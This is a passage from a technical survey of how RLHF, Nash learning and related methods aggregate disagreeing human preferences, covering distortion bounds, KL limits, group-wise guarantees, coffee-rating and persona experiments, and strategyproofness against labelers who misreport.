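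Response times might let us tell the two populations in the table apart without linking answers. If people decide faster when they care more, and their speeds are comparable, the votes for a would be quick in the first population and slow in the second.

### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

Aouad and colleagues keep the anonymous single comparisons and restrict how people may differ. Suppose the gap between any two responses is spread symmetrically around its mean, so that for every person whose gap is 0.3 above the mean, another person's is 0.3 below it. The majority then always favors the response that is better on average.

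To prove this, let t be the mean gap and e a random person's deviation from it, so the win rate is g(t) = E[σ(β(t + e))]. Deviations e and −e are equally common, and σ(βe) + σ(−βe) = 1, so g(0) is exactly one half. Since g increases with t, the win rate is above one half when the mean gap is positive and below one half when it is negative.

Their sign estimator uses this fact by choosing the reward function that agrees with the most comparisons. Ordinary reward fitting also matches how lopsided each win rate is, which causes errors when people disagree. With linear rewards, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the mean weights but not their length, which is enough to train a policy. Its error shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four for an ordinary fit. Maximizing the exact number of agreements is also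 computationally hard, so in practice they use a smooth approximation.

The estimator was tested on 200 personas that GPT-4o-mini simulated from real Americans' survey answers. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true mean weights was 41°, compared with 63° for the standard fit. The share of pairs that the estimate ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. The personas' preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violation. But the choice probabilities of two random personas differed by only ten percentage points on average, and real people may disagree more.

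Symmetry holds for tastes that follow a bell curve and in the standard economic models of varied preferences. It fails when a few people care much more than the rest. In the example where 70% of people prefer x by one unit and 30% prefer y by far more, x wins most comparisons, so both the sign estimator and the standard fit pick it. The sign estimator therefore does not protect a minority with a lot at stake.

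### Asking about every mix of features

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the average exactly from one anonymous comparison per person, without assuming symmetry. It does assume that utilities are linear in known features, that everyone's weights θ have length 1, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction q, meaning any mix of features. The basic version also assumes that people answer without error.

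A person says yes to a direction q if ⟨θ, q⟩ is positive. With two features, the directions that get a yes form a half circle centered on θ. If the developer picks directions at random, the average of the directions that get a yes (counting each no as zero) therefore points the same way as θ, and its length is 1/π for everybody. Averaging over people gives

E[q · (1 if yes, 0 if no)] = c·θ̄,

where θ̄ is the population's mean weights and c is a known constant, 1/π with two features. Nobody has to answer twice, because the averages simply add up across people.

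Suppose 20% of people have weights (1, 0) on two features and 80% have weights of about (−0.1, 0.995). If all comparisons differed only in the first feature, 80% of the answers would favor the response with less of it, although its mean weight is 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12. We can learn that the majority hardly cares about the first feature by asking questions that mix the two. How strongly people care about a feature shows in how much of another they would trade for it, which a single pair of responses cannot show.

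The assumption about length makes people comparable by counting someone who cares little about anything as much as someone who cares a great deal. The method therefore relies on a convention about scale, just as an equal β does. Finding suitable questions is also a practical obstacle, since a language model may be unable to write two answers that differ only in some odd mix of 4,096 features. Ge and colleagues list restricted questions as an open problem. The constant c also shrinks as features are added. With 4,096 features, c is about 0.006, and estimating the mean weights to within 0.1 takes roughly 1.3 million comparisons.

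One comparison per person identifies the mean but not any measure of inequality. Suppose half the people in one population have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), while a second population is split between (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every question splits both populations evenly, so the answers can't distinguish them, even though a response with features (1, 0) divides the first population and leaves the second indifferent. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, or one question about whether a preference is strong, are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. Two comparisons were not enough in the earlier table because the learner could ask about only a few responses, not every direction.

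### Noisy rankings

People can also rank a whole list. Alipour and Goyal analyze rankings in which each person draws a first choice with probability proportional to e^(βu), then draws each later choice from the remaining options in the same way. The order of any two options in such a ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model. A voting rule's distortion then depends heavily on which part of the ranking the rule uses.

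First choices are a poor guide to average welfare when there are many options. With β = 5 and 1,000 options, a person who values one option at 1 and the rest at 0 ranks it above any given alternative 99.3% of the time but puts it first only 13% of the time. Choosing a random person's favorite can therefore reduce average welfare by a factor of nearly m, the number of options. If everyone values one option slightly and the others at zero, that option comes first little more often than chance, even though enough pairwise comparisons would identify it as the favorite. Plurality has a similar problem, with a distortion of at least about 73 at β = 5 once there are about 150 options.

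Borda and Copeland, which use the pairwise contests, have a distortion of at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) for any number of options. This bound is about 5.07 at β = 5, twice the limit of Gölz and colleagues. Alipour and Goyal also show that a rule given only win margins rounded to a fixed precision must randomize to reach that limit. For large β, every deterministic rule of this kind has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, while the best randomized rule achieves about β/2.

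## How much average welfare RLHF and Nash learning keep

At β = 5, Nash learning guarantees 39% of the best average welfare, which matches the limit for anonymous comparisons. Ordinary RLHF guarantees less, and how much less depends largely on which responses the labelers compared.

### Why pooled rewards follow the Borda score

Suppose the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution μ. The Borda score of a response x is its average win rate against a random opponent:

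Borda(x) = Σ_y μ(y) · p(x ≻ y).

A response compared with itself counts as winning half the time. When all responses are equally common and people make no errors, ranking responses by this score gives the same order as a Borda election.

With unlimited data and a separate reward for every response, the pooled fit maximizes

Σ_x Σ_y μ(x) · μ(y) · p(x ≻ y) · log σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives the first-order condition

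Σ_y μ(y) · σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)) = Borda(x) for every response x.

The fitted rewards therefore reproduce each response's average win rate, though not necessarily its win rate against any particular opponent. The left side is the same increasing function of r̂(x) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for RLHF, where the labeler's identity is hidden from the reward model. Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and the ranking result to 2009 work by Lowell Bruce Anderson and others.

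Real reward models depart from this ideal case in two ways. First, they score all responses with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear model can then rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Second, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This turns the Borda rule into Copeland's rule and discards the size of each majority.

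The Borda score also depends on μ. If the sampled responses include ten paraphrases of one answer, that answer counts ten times as an opponent. Halpern and colleagues discuss a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbors, although someone still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near.

### RLHF without a KL limit

Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO always give the response with the highest Borda score. The following population, adapted from a proof by Gölz and colleagues, shows how this response can fail to maximize average welfare at β = 5.

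| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% of people | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% of people | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 66% of people | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | 0.264 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

Response a has the highest average welfare. It also wins 50.2% of its comparisons with b and 57.9% of those with c. Response c wins 50.5% of its comparisons with b.

Now suppose 98% of the sampled responses are versions of b, and a and c make up 1% each. Labelers then judge a and c almost entirely against b, and c does slightly better against b than a does. Response c has the highest Borda score, so RLHF picks it and keeps 31% of the best average welfare. If the three responses were equally common, a's Borda score would be 52.7% and c's would be 47.6%, and RLHF would pick a.

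It would take more than 100,000 comparisons of each response to reliably detect the difference between 50.2% and 50.5%, so a real dataset of this kind could lead to either choice.

Gölz and colleagues limit how bad the Borda winner can be by applying their linearization lemma, which bounds win rates by average utilities. As before, S = σ(β) − 1/2. Let D = (β/4)/S, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. Let x̂ be the Borda winner, x* the response with the highest average welfare, and W(μ) the average welfare of a random opponent.

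The average Borda score is 1/2, so x̂ wins at least half of its comparisons, and the lemma gives

W(μ) ≤ D · W(x̂).

The Borda score of x̂ is also at least as high as that of x*. Applying the lemma to both scores gives

S · W(x*) ≤ (β/4) · W(x̂) + (β/4 − S) · W(μ).

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives W(x*) ≤ D² · W(x̂). For large β, D is about β/2, so this bound on the distortion grows like β².

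Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound that approaches β, about twice the minimax limit D. Alipour and Goyal found an upper bound of 2D for Borda on full rankings, which also applies here because sampling a response more often has the same effect as adding copies of it to the list. Together, these bounds show that the worst case grows like β. The table shows the share of the best average welfare that each method is guaranteed to keep, using the smaller of the two upper bounds on distortion for RLHF.

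| β | Nash learning | RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | Between 85% and 90% |
| 5 | 39% | Between 20% and 29% |
| 10 | 20% | Between 10% and 12% |

The same analysis covers some leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The site ranks models with a pooled Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues note that its top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the two models in a pair are not independent draws from one distribution. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF with a KL limit can have unbounded distortion at any β when pairs are chosen in a correlated way.

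### Nash learning as a game between policies

Nash learning, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, doesn't fit a reward function. It imagines a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each policy gives a response, x from π and y from π′, and a random person picks the better one. The first player's payoff is the win rate minus the loss rate:

V(π, π′) = E[p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x)].

The other player's payoff is the negative of this, so the game is zero-sum. Nash learning chooses the policy with the best worst-case payoff:

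π_N = the policy π that maximizes min over π′ of V(π, π′).

If there is a KL limit, both players must respect it.

The game is symmetric, and a player who copies the opponent's policy gets a payoff of zero, so neither player can guarantee more than zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each can guarantee exactly zero. Therefore, no allowed policy beats π_N on average.

If one response beats every other by majority, as response a does in the table above, Nash learning without a KL limit always gives that response, however rarely it appeared in the comparisons. Majorities can also form a cycle. If three equal groups rank three responses x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and Nash learning gives each response a third of the time. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery.

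The proof that Nash learning reaches the minimax limit takes only a few lines. Let π* be the allowed policy with the highest average welfare. Since π* cannot beat π_N, the win rate of π_N against π* is at least 1/2. The upper half of the linearization lemma then gives

0 ≤ p(π_N ≻ π*) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · W(π_N) − S · W(π*).

Rearranging,

W(π*)/W(π_N) ≤ (β/4)/S = D.

This equals the minimax limit, about 2.53 at β = 5. RLHF's bound uses the lemma twice because it compares x̂ and x* through their common opponents. Nash learning's bound compares the learned policy with π* directly, even though π* is unknown.

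The proof works with or without a KL limit. It requires only that both players choose from the same closed, convex set of policies, so other ways of keeping a policy near the reference would also work. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the guarantee holds against every policy no farther from the reference than the learned one. The bound doesn't depend on μ, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing, because the game uses each pair's win rate regardless of how common the pair is.

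This independence from μ has a drawback when data are finite, because Nash learning needs a reasonable estimate of every win rate. The error in the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues therefore depends on how rare the rarest response is. With 100 equally common responses there are 4,950 pairs, and 100,000 comparisons provide only about 20 for each. A language model has far more possible responses, so in practice Nash learning has to predict most win rates from similar pairs, and the theorem doesn't cover the errors in those predictions. A linear program can find the equilibrium for a short list of responses, but for open-ended text, developers approximate it by training a policy against its own outputs.

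### How a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

A KL limit can force RLHF to choose between responses whose rewards it has estimated badly. The next example, at β = 5, follows a construction by Gölz and colleagues.

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Response c is by far the best, but suppose the reference policy almost never gives it and gives a and b about half the time each. With a KL limit of log 2, the new policy can move all its probability to a or to b, but it can hardly ever give c. The best allowed policy almost always gives a.

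Suppose also that 99% of the responses in the comparison data are c, with a and b at 0.5% each. Nearly all the learner's information about a and b then comes from comparisons with c. Response b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c, mostly because of the small group that loves it, while a wins only 3.2%. The majority values a at 0.2, but this barely raises its win rate against c, because people rarely pick a response they value so much less than the alternative.

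As a result, b has the higher Borda score and fitted reward. RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b and keeps about 15% of the best allowed policy's welfare. Nash learning moves to a because it uses the win rate between a and b, which is 71% in a's favor.

The mistake happens when RLHF fits the reward. The win rate between a and b implies a reward gap of 0.89 in a's favor, but no single reward function can match all three win rates. Labelers rarely compare a and b, so that pair has little weight in the fit, and the fitted reward has a gap of 0.05 in b's favor. Without a KL limit, this error would be harmless because the policy would give c. The limit rules out c, so the choice between a and b matters.

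In the original proof, the small group is a share 10/(10 + e^β) of the population and the majority values a at 1/β. The average welfare of a divided by that of b is then

e^β/(10β).

This is 3 at β = 5, 220 at β = 10, and about 22,000 at β = 15. Nash learning's distortion at β = 15 is at most 7.5.

However, the example needs an extreme reference policy. The fitted gap between c and b is almost 70 times the gap between b and a, so RLHF tends to use its KL allowance to raise the probability of c instead of b. RLHF gives b 95% of the time only if the reference probability of c is below about 10^(−90). A language model can easily give a single long text a probability that low, but it is less plausible that it would do so for a whole class of good answers that also makes up 99% of the comparison data.

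### The reply on mismatched data

Gölz and colleagues left open the case where the comparisons come from the reference policy (μ = π_ref). Oko, Ulichney and colleagues largely resolved it in 2026 in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

They analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before the policy is optimized. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between μ and π_ref, so that a larger B allows a larger mismatch. In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime of KL regularization, the distortion of RLHF is of order

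β · B,

up to logarithmic factors. They prove both an upper and a lower bound of this order. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

The three-response example shows why matching helps. If the comparisons came from its reference policy, nearly all of them would involve only a and b. The fitted reward would then reflect a's 71% win rate, and RLHF would choose a.

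The exponential loss is consistent with this result because the 2025 proof uses an exponentially large mismatch. The proof sets the reference probability of c below e^(−2e^β), so the log ratio is about 300 at β = 5 and 44,000 at β = 10. When B is this large, a distortion of order βB is also exponential in β.

The reply shows that disagreement among users under a KL limit isn't enough to cause an exponential loss, at least with clipped rewards, although the 2025 result could suggest that RLHF fails badly in all such cases. A developer can avoid the exponential loss by collecting comparisons of responses from the model that is about to be trained. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss from a mismatch is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and presents this as theoretical support for using RLHF.

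That conclusion may be too optimistic for long texts. Suppose the comparison data come from another model, and the two models' log probabilities differ by 0.1 per token on some 500-token response. The log ratio for that response is 50, so B must be at least 50. With β = 5, βB is at least 250, and a guarantee of that order is almost worthless. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out a large one. Developers who reuse public datasets such as PRISM, whose responses come from 21 models, are in this position.

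Nash learning also keeps some advantage when the comparisons come from the reference policy (μ = π_ref). Its distortion is exactly D, while RLHF that is only optimal up to a constant could be several times worse. The lower bound for ordinary RLHF without a KL limit still applies in this case, and at β = 5 it is 3.48, compared with 2.53 for Nash learning. A developer with fresh comparisons from the reference policy has much less reason to switch from RLHF than the 2025 paper implied, but one with old or borrowed comparisons still has good reason to switch.

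### One policy for many overlapping groups

A policy with a good guarantee for the whole population can still do badly for part of it. Brodkey and colleagues therefore look for a policy that meets the bound D within each of a list of groups, such as people over 50, parents and experts. The policy can depend on the user's groups, and each group has its own benchmark.

If the groups don't overlap, running Nash learning separately on each one is enough. But a parent over 50 belongs to both the parent group and the over-50 group, and can receive only one distribution over responses. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would avoid this problem, but ten groups can form 1,024 combinations, and most would have very little data.

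Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one "specialist" for each group. A specialist is a distribution over responses together with a weight. Training goes through the users one at a time:

1. The algorithm mixes the specialists of all the groups the user belongs to, in proportion to their weights and learning rates. If a user's two specialists give response a 80% and 30% of the time and count equally, the mixture gives it 55% of the time.
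2. The user compares two responses. In the active version, one comes from the current mixture and the other is a random alternative. In the passive version, every pair is equally likely.
3. The winner gets a positive score, proportional to the mixture's probability of giving the loser. The loser gets a negative score, proportional to the probability of the winner. The algorithm also corrects for how likely it was to show that pair.
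4. Each of the user's specialists shifts probability toward responses with higher scores, within the KL limit. Specialists that score better than the mixture gain weight.

The final policy is the average of the mixtures from all rounds. To answer a new user, the system can pick a past round at random and use that round's mixture for the user. The algorithm doesn't need to know β, anyone's utilities or the sizes of the groups.

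Together, the updates prevent any fixed distribution from beating the policy within a group. A distribution could do so only if it beat the group's specialist or if the specialist beat the mixture. The shifts in probability prevent the first and the changes in weight prevent the second, each up to an error that shrinks with more data. Applying the linearization lemma within each group then turns this result about win rates into the bound D on welfare.

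For a group that makes up a share p_k of the population, the error after T comparisons is of order

√((m − 1) · (1 + τ + log(K/δ) + log log T)/(T · p_k))

in the active version, with m responses, K groups, a KL limit of τ and a failure probability of δ. The passive version replaces m − 1 with the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2. Adding groups to the list costs little, but a group with 1% of the population needs 100 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population does for the same error.

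The constants are large. With four responses, six groups, τ = 0.5 and 3,000 comparisons, the full formula gives an error bound of 0.85 for the whole population at 95% confidence. A policy that lost every comparison would have an error of 1, so the guarantee is weak at this scale.

No method can improve on D for every list of groups, because membership may be unrelated to what people want. When membership is informative, the bound that Brodkey and colleagues base on R, the gap between people's own favorites and the best common policy, is much better. Within one group, R has two parts, the loss from disagreement among members and the loss from the KL limit. If all members share a favorite response and the limit allows the policy to always give it, R is zero and the group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate. In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite tastes, R falls from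 1/2 in the whole population to zero within each group.

### Experiments with coffee drinkers and simulated readers

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, a public dataset in which people rated four coffees. They set aside about 10% of the data to help choose groups, which left 3,369 respondents. One of the six overlapping groups included everyone, and the others were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

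The researchers used the rescaled ratings as utilities. Each respondent in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which the coffee with the higher rating always won and ties were broken at random. The reference policy chose each of the four coffees equally often, and the KL limit of 0.5 allowed any one coffee's share to rise from 25% to about 73%. The researchers trained on 90% of the respondents, measured welfare on the rest, and repeated this with many splits and random seeds.

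They also ran a synthetic study in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated six fixed answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. They combined separately drawn ratings from the same persona to produce 1,497 artificial respondents. The table shows the average distortion in the worst-off group of each run, where lower is better.

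| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained reference policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-off group kept about 93% of its benchmark welfare with GLHF and 78% with Nash learning. The 95% interval for the difference in distortion runs from 0.15 to 0.25. GLHF with a single group did about as badly as Nash learning, so nearly all of the gain comes from using group membership.

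The untrained policy, which serves the four coffees at random, is a more demanding comparison. It gave the worst-off group a distortion of 1.12, better than Nash learning and only slightly worse than GLHF. Nash learning raised average welfare in the whole population but lowered it in several subgroups. In the synthetic study, random choice did badly partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong, so every group could gain from training.

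When comparisons are error-free, β and D are both infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Bradley–Terry noise at β = 4, where D is about 2.07. The worst-group distortion was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning on the coffee data, and 1.06 and 1.32 on the synthetic data. With much noisier comparisons, at β = 1/2 and β = 1, the passive version of GLHF did slightly worse than the untrained policy on the coffee data.

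Choosing pairs actively helped, but less than using the groups did. It lowered the worst-group distortion from 1.09 to 1.08 in the coffee study and from 1.10 to 1.07 in the synthetic study. In the synthetic study, the active version matched the passive version's final result with 674 comparisons, about half of the training data.

The choice of groups probably favors GLHF. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgment after seeing part of the data, and included some whose tastes differed from the average. In the synthetic study, the persona determines how likely each rating is, so artificial respondents with the same persona differ only by chance. Age or education is likely to predict a real reader's preferences less well. Both studies also cover a single choice among four or six options, for which 3,000 comparisons are plenty. A chatbot would have to learn what each group wants across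 many prompts.

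## Labelers who misreport to steer the policy

The earlier results assume that labelers answer honestly. But a labeler who knows how a method works may get a policy they prefer by lying. Park and colleagues compare this to online ratings, where some users give extreme scores to pull the overall rating toward their own view.

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a dishonest labeler picks false weights and answers every comparison as someone with those weights would. The labeler gains if this raises their utility J_i, calculated with their true weights.

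Their simplest example uses the earlier pair of labelers, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), who compare response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and response b, with features (3/4, 0). The table shows what happens when labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature.

| Labeler 1 reports | Mean reported weights | Apparent welfare of a | Apparent welfare of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 | a |
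| (1, −1) | (1/2, 0) | 1/4 | 3/8 | b |

The lie raises labeler 1's true utility from 1/2 to 3/4, but average welfare falls by 1/8, which leaves an approximation ratio of 75%.

A developer would struggle to notice this lie. At β = 1, an honest labeler 1 picks b over a 56% of the time, and someone with weights (1, −1) does so 68% of the time. Any rate above 62% is enough to change the outcome. Capping the length of the reported weights doesn't prevent the lie either. With a cap of 1, labeler 1 can report (0.45, −0.89) and still get b.

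Labeler 2 can exaggerate too. With only two responses, if every labeler exaggerates as far as the cap allows, all the reported reward gaps have the same size. The method then becomes a majority vote and loses all information about how strongly people care.

MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest utility, is vulnerable to the same lie. Suppose labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) and the policy must always give the same response. Response a is worth 1/2 to both labelers, while b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2, so the method picks a. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1, and the method picks b. Here the lie raises average welfare from 1/2 to 9/16, which is possible because the method doesn't maximize the average.

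### How much damage one liar can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one labeler's lie eliminates nearly all the welfare. The version below has 11 labelers and weights of length at most 10.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (0.9999, 0, 0) | (0, 0.01, 0.99995) |
| Total reward to ten honest labelers with weights (1, 0, 0) | 9.999 | 0 |
| True reward to the liar, with weights (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
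| Reward the liar reports, with weights (0, 0, 10) | 0 | 9.9995 |

The reported total is slightly higher for b, so a learner that maximizes average welfare picks it. The liar gains only 0.01, and the ten others lose almost everything. The policy achieves 0.1% of the best possible welfare, and adjusting the features can make this share arbitrarily small.

The preprint gives a loss of almost BL in total welfare, where B is the cap on the length of the weights and L is the cap on the length of the features. The loss in average welfare is less alarming, at only about BL/k for k labelers.

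In fact, no single liar can cause a large average loss when there are many labelers. A lie changes the mean weights by a vector of length at most 2B/k. Write θ̄ for the true mean weights, θ̃ for the reported ones, and z* and ẑ for the mean features of the best policy and the chosen one. The learner chose ẑ because ⟨θ̃, ẑ⟩ is at least ⟨θ̃, z*⟩, so

W* − W(π̂) = ⟨θ̄, z* − ẑ⟩ ≤ ⟨θ̄ − θ̃, z* − ẑ⟩ ≤ (2B/k) · 2L = 4BL/k.

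With B = L = 1 and 1,000 labelers, one liar can lower average social welfare by at most 0.004. The ratio can still approach zero because the honest labelers' weights are only a tenth as long as the cap in the example, and shorter than the cap by a factor of k − 1 in general, which makes W* small when k is large. A cap close to the length of typical weights therefore protects well against one liar, but less well against many. If 10% of the labelers lie, the bound rises to 0.4BL.

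### What strategyproofness costs a deterministic policy

A developer might prefer a method that removes the incentive to lie. But if the policy always gives the same response to a prompt, such a method may have to follow one labeler and ignore the rest. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a deterministic voting rule is strategyproof for all possible rankings and at least three options can win, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

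To apply the theorem, take one prompt with at least four responses, and give each response its own feature, so that a labeler's weights are simply their rewards. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at 1 − δ, and the rest at almost nothing, with a last choice worth exactly 0. Here δ is a tiny positive number. Assume that the learner sees the reported rewards exactly. A strategyproof learning method then works as a strategyproof voting rule, which leaves two possibilities:

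- The method has a dictator. Suppose the dictator ranks x first and y second, while everyone else ranks y first and x last. The method picks x, which has an average welfare of 1/k, although y has an average welfare of almost 1.
- At most two responses can ever win. If every labeler ranks two other responses first and second, the winner is worth almost nothing to anyone, although the best response is worth 1 to everyone.

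As δ shrinks, the loss approaches (k − 1)/k in the first case and 1 in the second. A deterministic strategyproof method therefore has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k and can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best welfare. With ten labelers, the worst-case loss is at least 0.9 and the guaranteed ratio is at most 10%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues state these bounds for randomized methods too. In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version, they repeat that any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the optimal policy.

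### Randomized policies

If rewards are never negative, a simple randomized method guarantees a share of exactly 1/k. It draws one labeler at random and uses π_i, the policy that labeler i likes best. Lying can only replace a labeler's favorite policy with one they like no better, so the method is strategyproof. Its average welfare is

(1/k) Σ_i W(π_i) ≥ (1/k) Σ_i J_i(π_i)/k ≥ (1/k) Σ_i J_i(π*)/k = W*/k.

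The first inequality comes from leaving out everything that the other labelers get from π_i, and the second holds because labeler i likes π_i at least as much as π*. Always following the same labeler has no such guarantee, since that person might have almost nothing at stake.

The preprint uses a second theorem of Gibbard's, from 1977, to show that no randomized method can do better. As Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen explain, this theorem allows any truthful rule that uses a single voter's ballot, including rules that don't always pick that voter's favorite, such as flipping a coin between the voter's two favorites. The preprint describes the theorem too narrowly, as allowing only mixtures of dictatorships, which always pick one voter's favorite, and "duples", which always choose between the same two options.

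The preprint's proof fails for a rule that draws a random labeler and then flips a coin between their two favorite responses. In the proof's worst case, each of the k labelers has a different favorite worth 1, and all of them rank the same response, y, second, at just under 1. Following a random labeler's first choice gives an average welfare of only about 1/k. The coin flip picks y half the time, which raises the average to about 1/2 + 1/(2k). With ten labelers, that is 55% of the best welfare instead of 10%.

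A different example fixes the proof for methods that use only rankings. In it, each labeler has r private favorites that they value slightly more than y and that everyone else values at almost nothing. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that if a truthful rule depends on only one ballot and treats all options alike, an option ranked below r others on that ballot wins with probability at most 1/(r + 1). If its probability were higher, some option ranked above it would have a lower probability, and the voter could gain by swapping the two.

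As r grows, the probability of y approaches zero, and every other response has an average welfare of about 1/k. If the developer first shuffles the options at random, duples rarely include y, so they do no better. Shuffling also makes any rule treat all options alike, without lowering its guarantee. With ten labelers and 100 private favorites each, no truthful ranking-based method can guarantee more than about 11% of the optimal average welfare.

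RLHF methods also use information about how strongly people care, and Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover truthful randomized rules of that kind. But a direct argument shows that they can't guarantee a higher ratio either:

1. Suppose there are k responses, and labeler i gets a reward of s_i from response i and nothing from the others. Whatever s_i is, labeler i simply wants response i to be as likely as possible. In a strategyproof method, its probability therefore can't depend on the s_i that labeler i reports.
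2. Let every s_i equal a tiny number η. Some response must have a probability of at most 1/k.
3. Raise that response's reward to its one supporter from η to 1. The probability stays the same, but this response now accounts for nearly all the available welfare, so the method keeps at most 1/k + η of the best.

The limit of 1/k on the ratio therefore applies to every strategyproof method, and following a random labeler achieves it. The bound on suboptimality is less certain, because the best average welfare in this last example is only 1/k and the loss can't be close to (k − 1)/k. A randomized method that combines several people's intensities might have a much smaller worst-case loss than the preprint's bound.

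### Truthful voting with a fixed list of responses

The limit of 1/k is a worst case over problems with any number of responses, and better guarantees are possible when there are few responses. A developer can ignore the labelers and pick one of the m responses at random, which is strategyproof and keeps at least 1/m of the best welfare if rewards are never negative. With 1,000 labelers and four responses, this guarantees 25% of the best welfare, while a deterministic strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 0.1%.

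Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen look for better truthful rules for range voting, where voters score each option from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. They rescale each voter's utilities so that the worst option is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Their rule picks a random option three quarters of the time, and otherwise draws a random voter and picks at random from that voter's top √m options (rounded down), where m is the number of options. With 100 options, these are the voter's top ten. The rule is truthful because a voter who puts a less-liked option in the top ten can only lower their own expected utility.

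This rule guarantees a share of at least 0.37 · m^(−3/4) for any number of voters. Choosing an option at random covers the cases where even the best option has a low total or voters like many options. In all other cases, many voters have the best option among their √m favorites. The guarantee is below the 1/m from choosing at random when there are fewer than 54 options, and barely above it for 100 options (1.2% compared with 1%). The improvement is substantial only on very long lists, such as 10,000 options (0.037% compared with 0.01%).

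*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) raises the guarantee to order m^(−2/3) when there are at least as many voters as options. Its rule draws a random voter, then with equal probability picks either that voter's favorite or a random option from their top m^(1/3).

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen had already proved that no truthful rule based on rankings can exceed this order. In their example with 1,001 options, 1,000 voters each have a different favorite and care about little else. Another 100 voters each have ten favorites of their own and value one common option, x, almost as much. Option x has about 50 times the total utility of any other, but no truthful rule based on rankings can elect it even 1% of the time. Such a rule therefore achieves at most about 3% of the best possible welfare.

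With a million labelers and 100 responses, 1.2% is far above 1/k, but the results don't conflict. The repaired proof needs kr + 1 responses, which is r private favorites for each of the k labelers plus one more, so it can't apply with only 100. The argument with tiny stakes works with few responses, but it fails once rescaling makes every labeler's favorite worth 1.

Lee shows that without this rescaling, the guarantee falls to 1/m, the same as choosing at random. Lee's proof assumes that a truthful rule must ignore the scores, although Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe truthful rules that use them. The argument with tiny stakes gives the same limit without that assumption, as long as there are at least as many labelers as responses.

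The loss is much smaller when there are very few options. With three options, rescaled utilities and many voters, the best guarantee for a truthful rule based on rankings is between 61.6% and 64.1% of the maximum welfare, and a truthful rule that uses scores guarantees more than 66%. With two options, majority rule is truthful, and it is optimal because rescaling gives every voter the same amount at stake.

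### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is nearly strategyproof under an assumption about which policies are possible. It replaces the mean of the labelers' weights with the median:

1. Fit each labeler's weights separately by maximum likelihood. These fits are the "MLEs" (maximum-likelihood estimates) in the method's name.
2. Around each fit, draw a confidence set, which is a region that contains the labeler's reported weights with high probability.
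3. Take one weight vector from each labeler's set and find the median of each feature's weights. Repeat this for every possible combination of vectors to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

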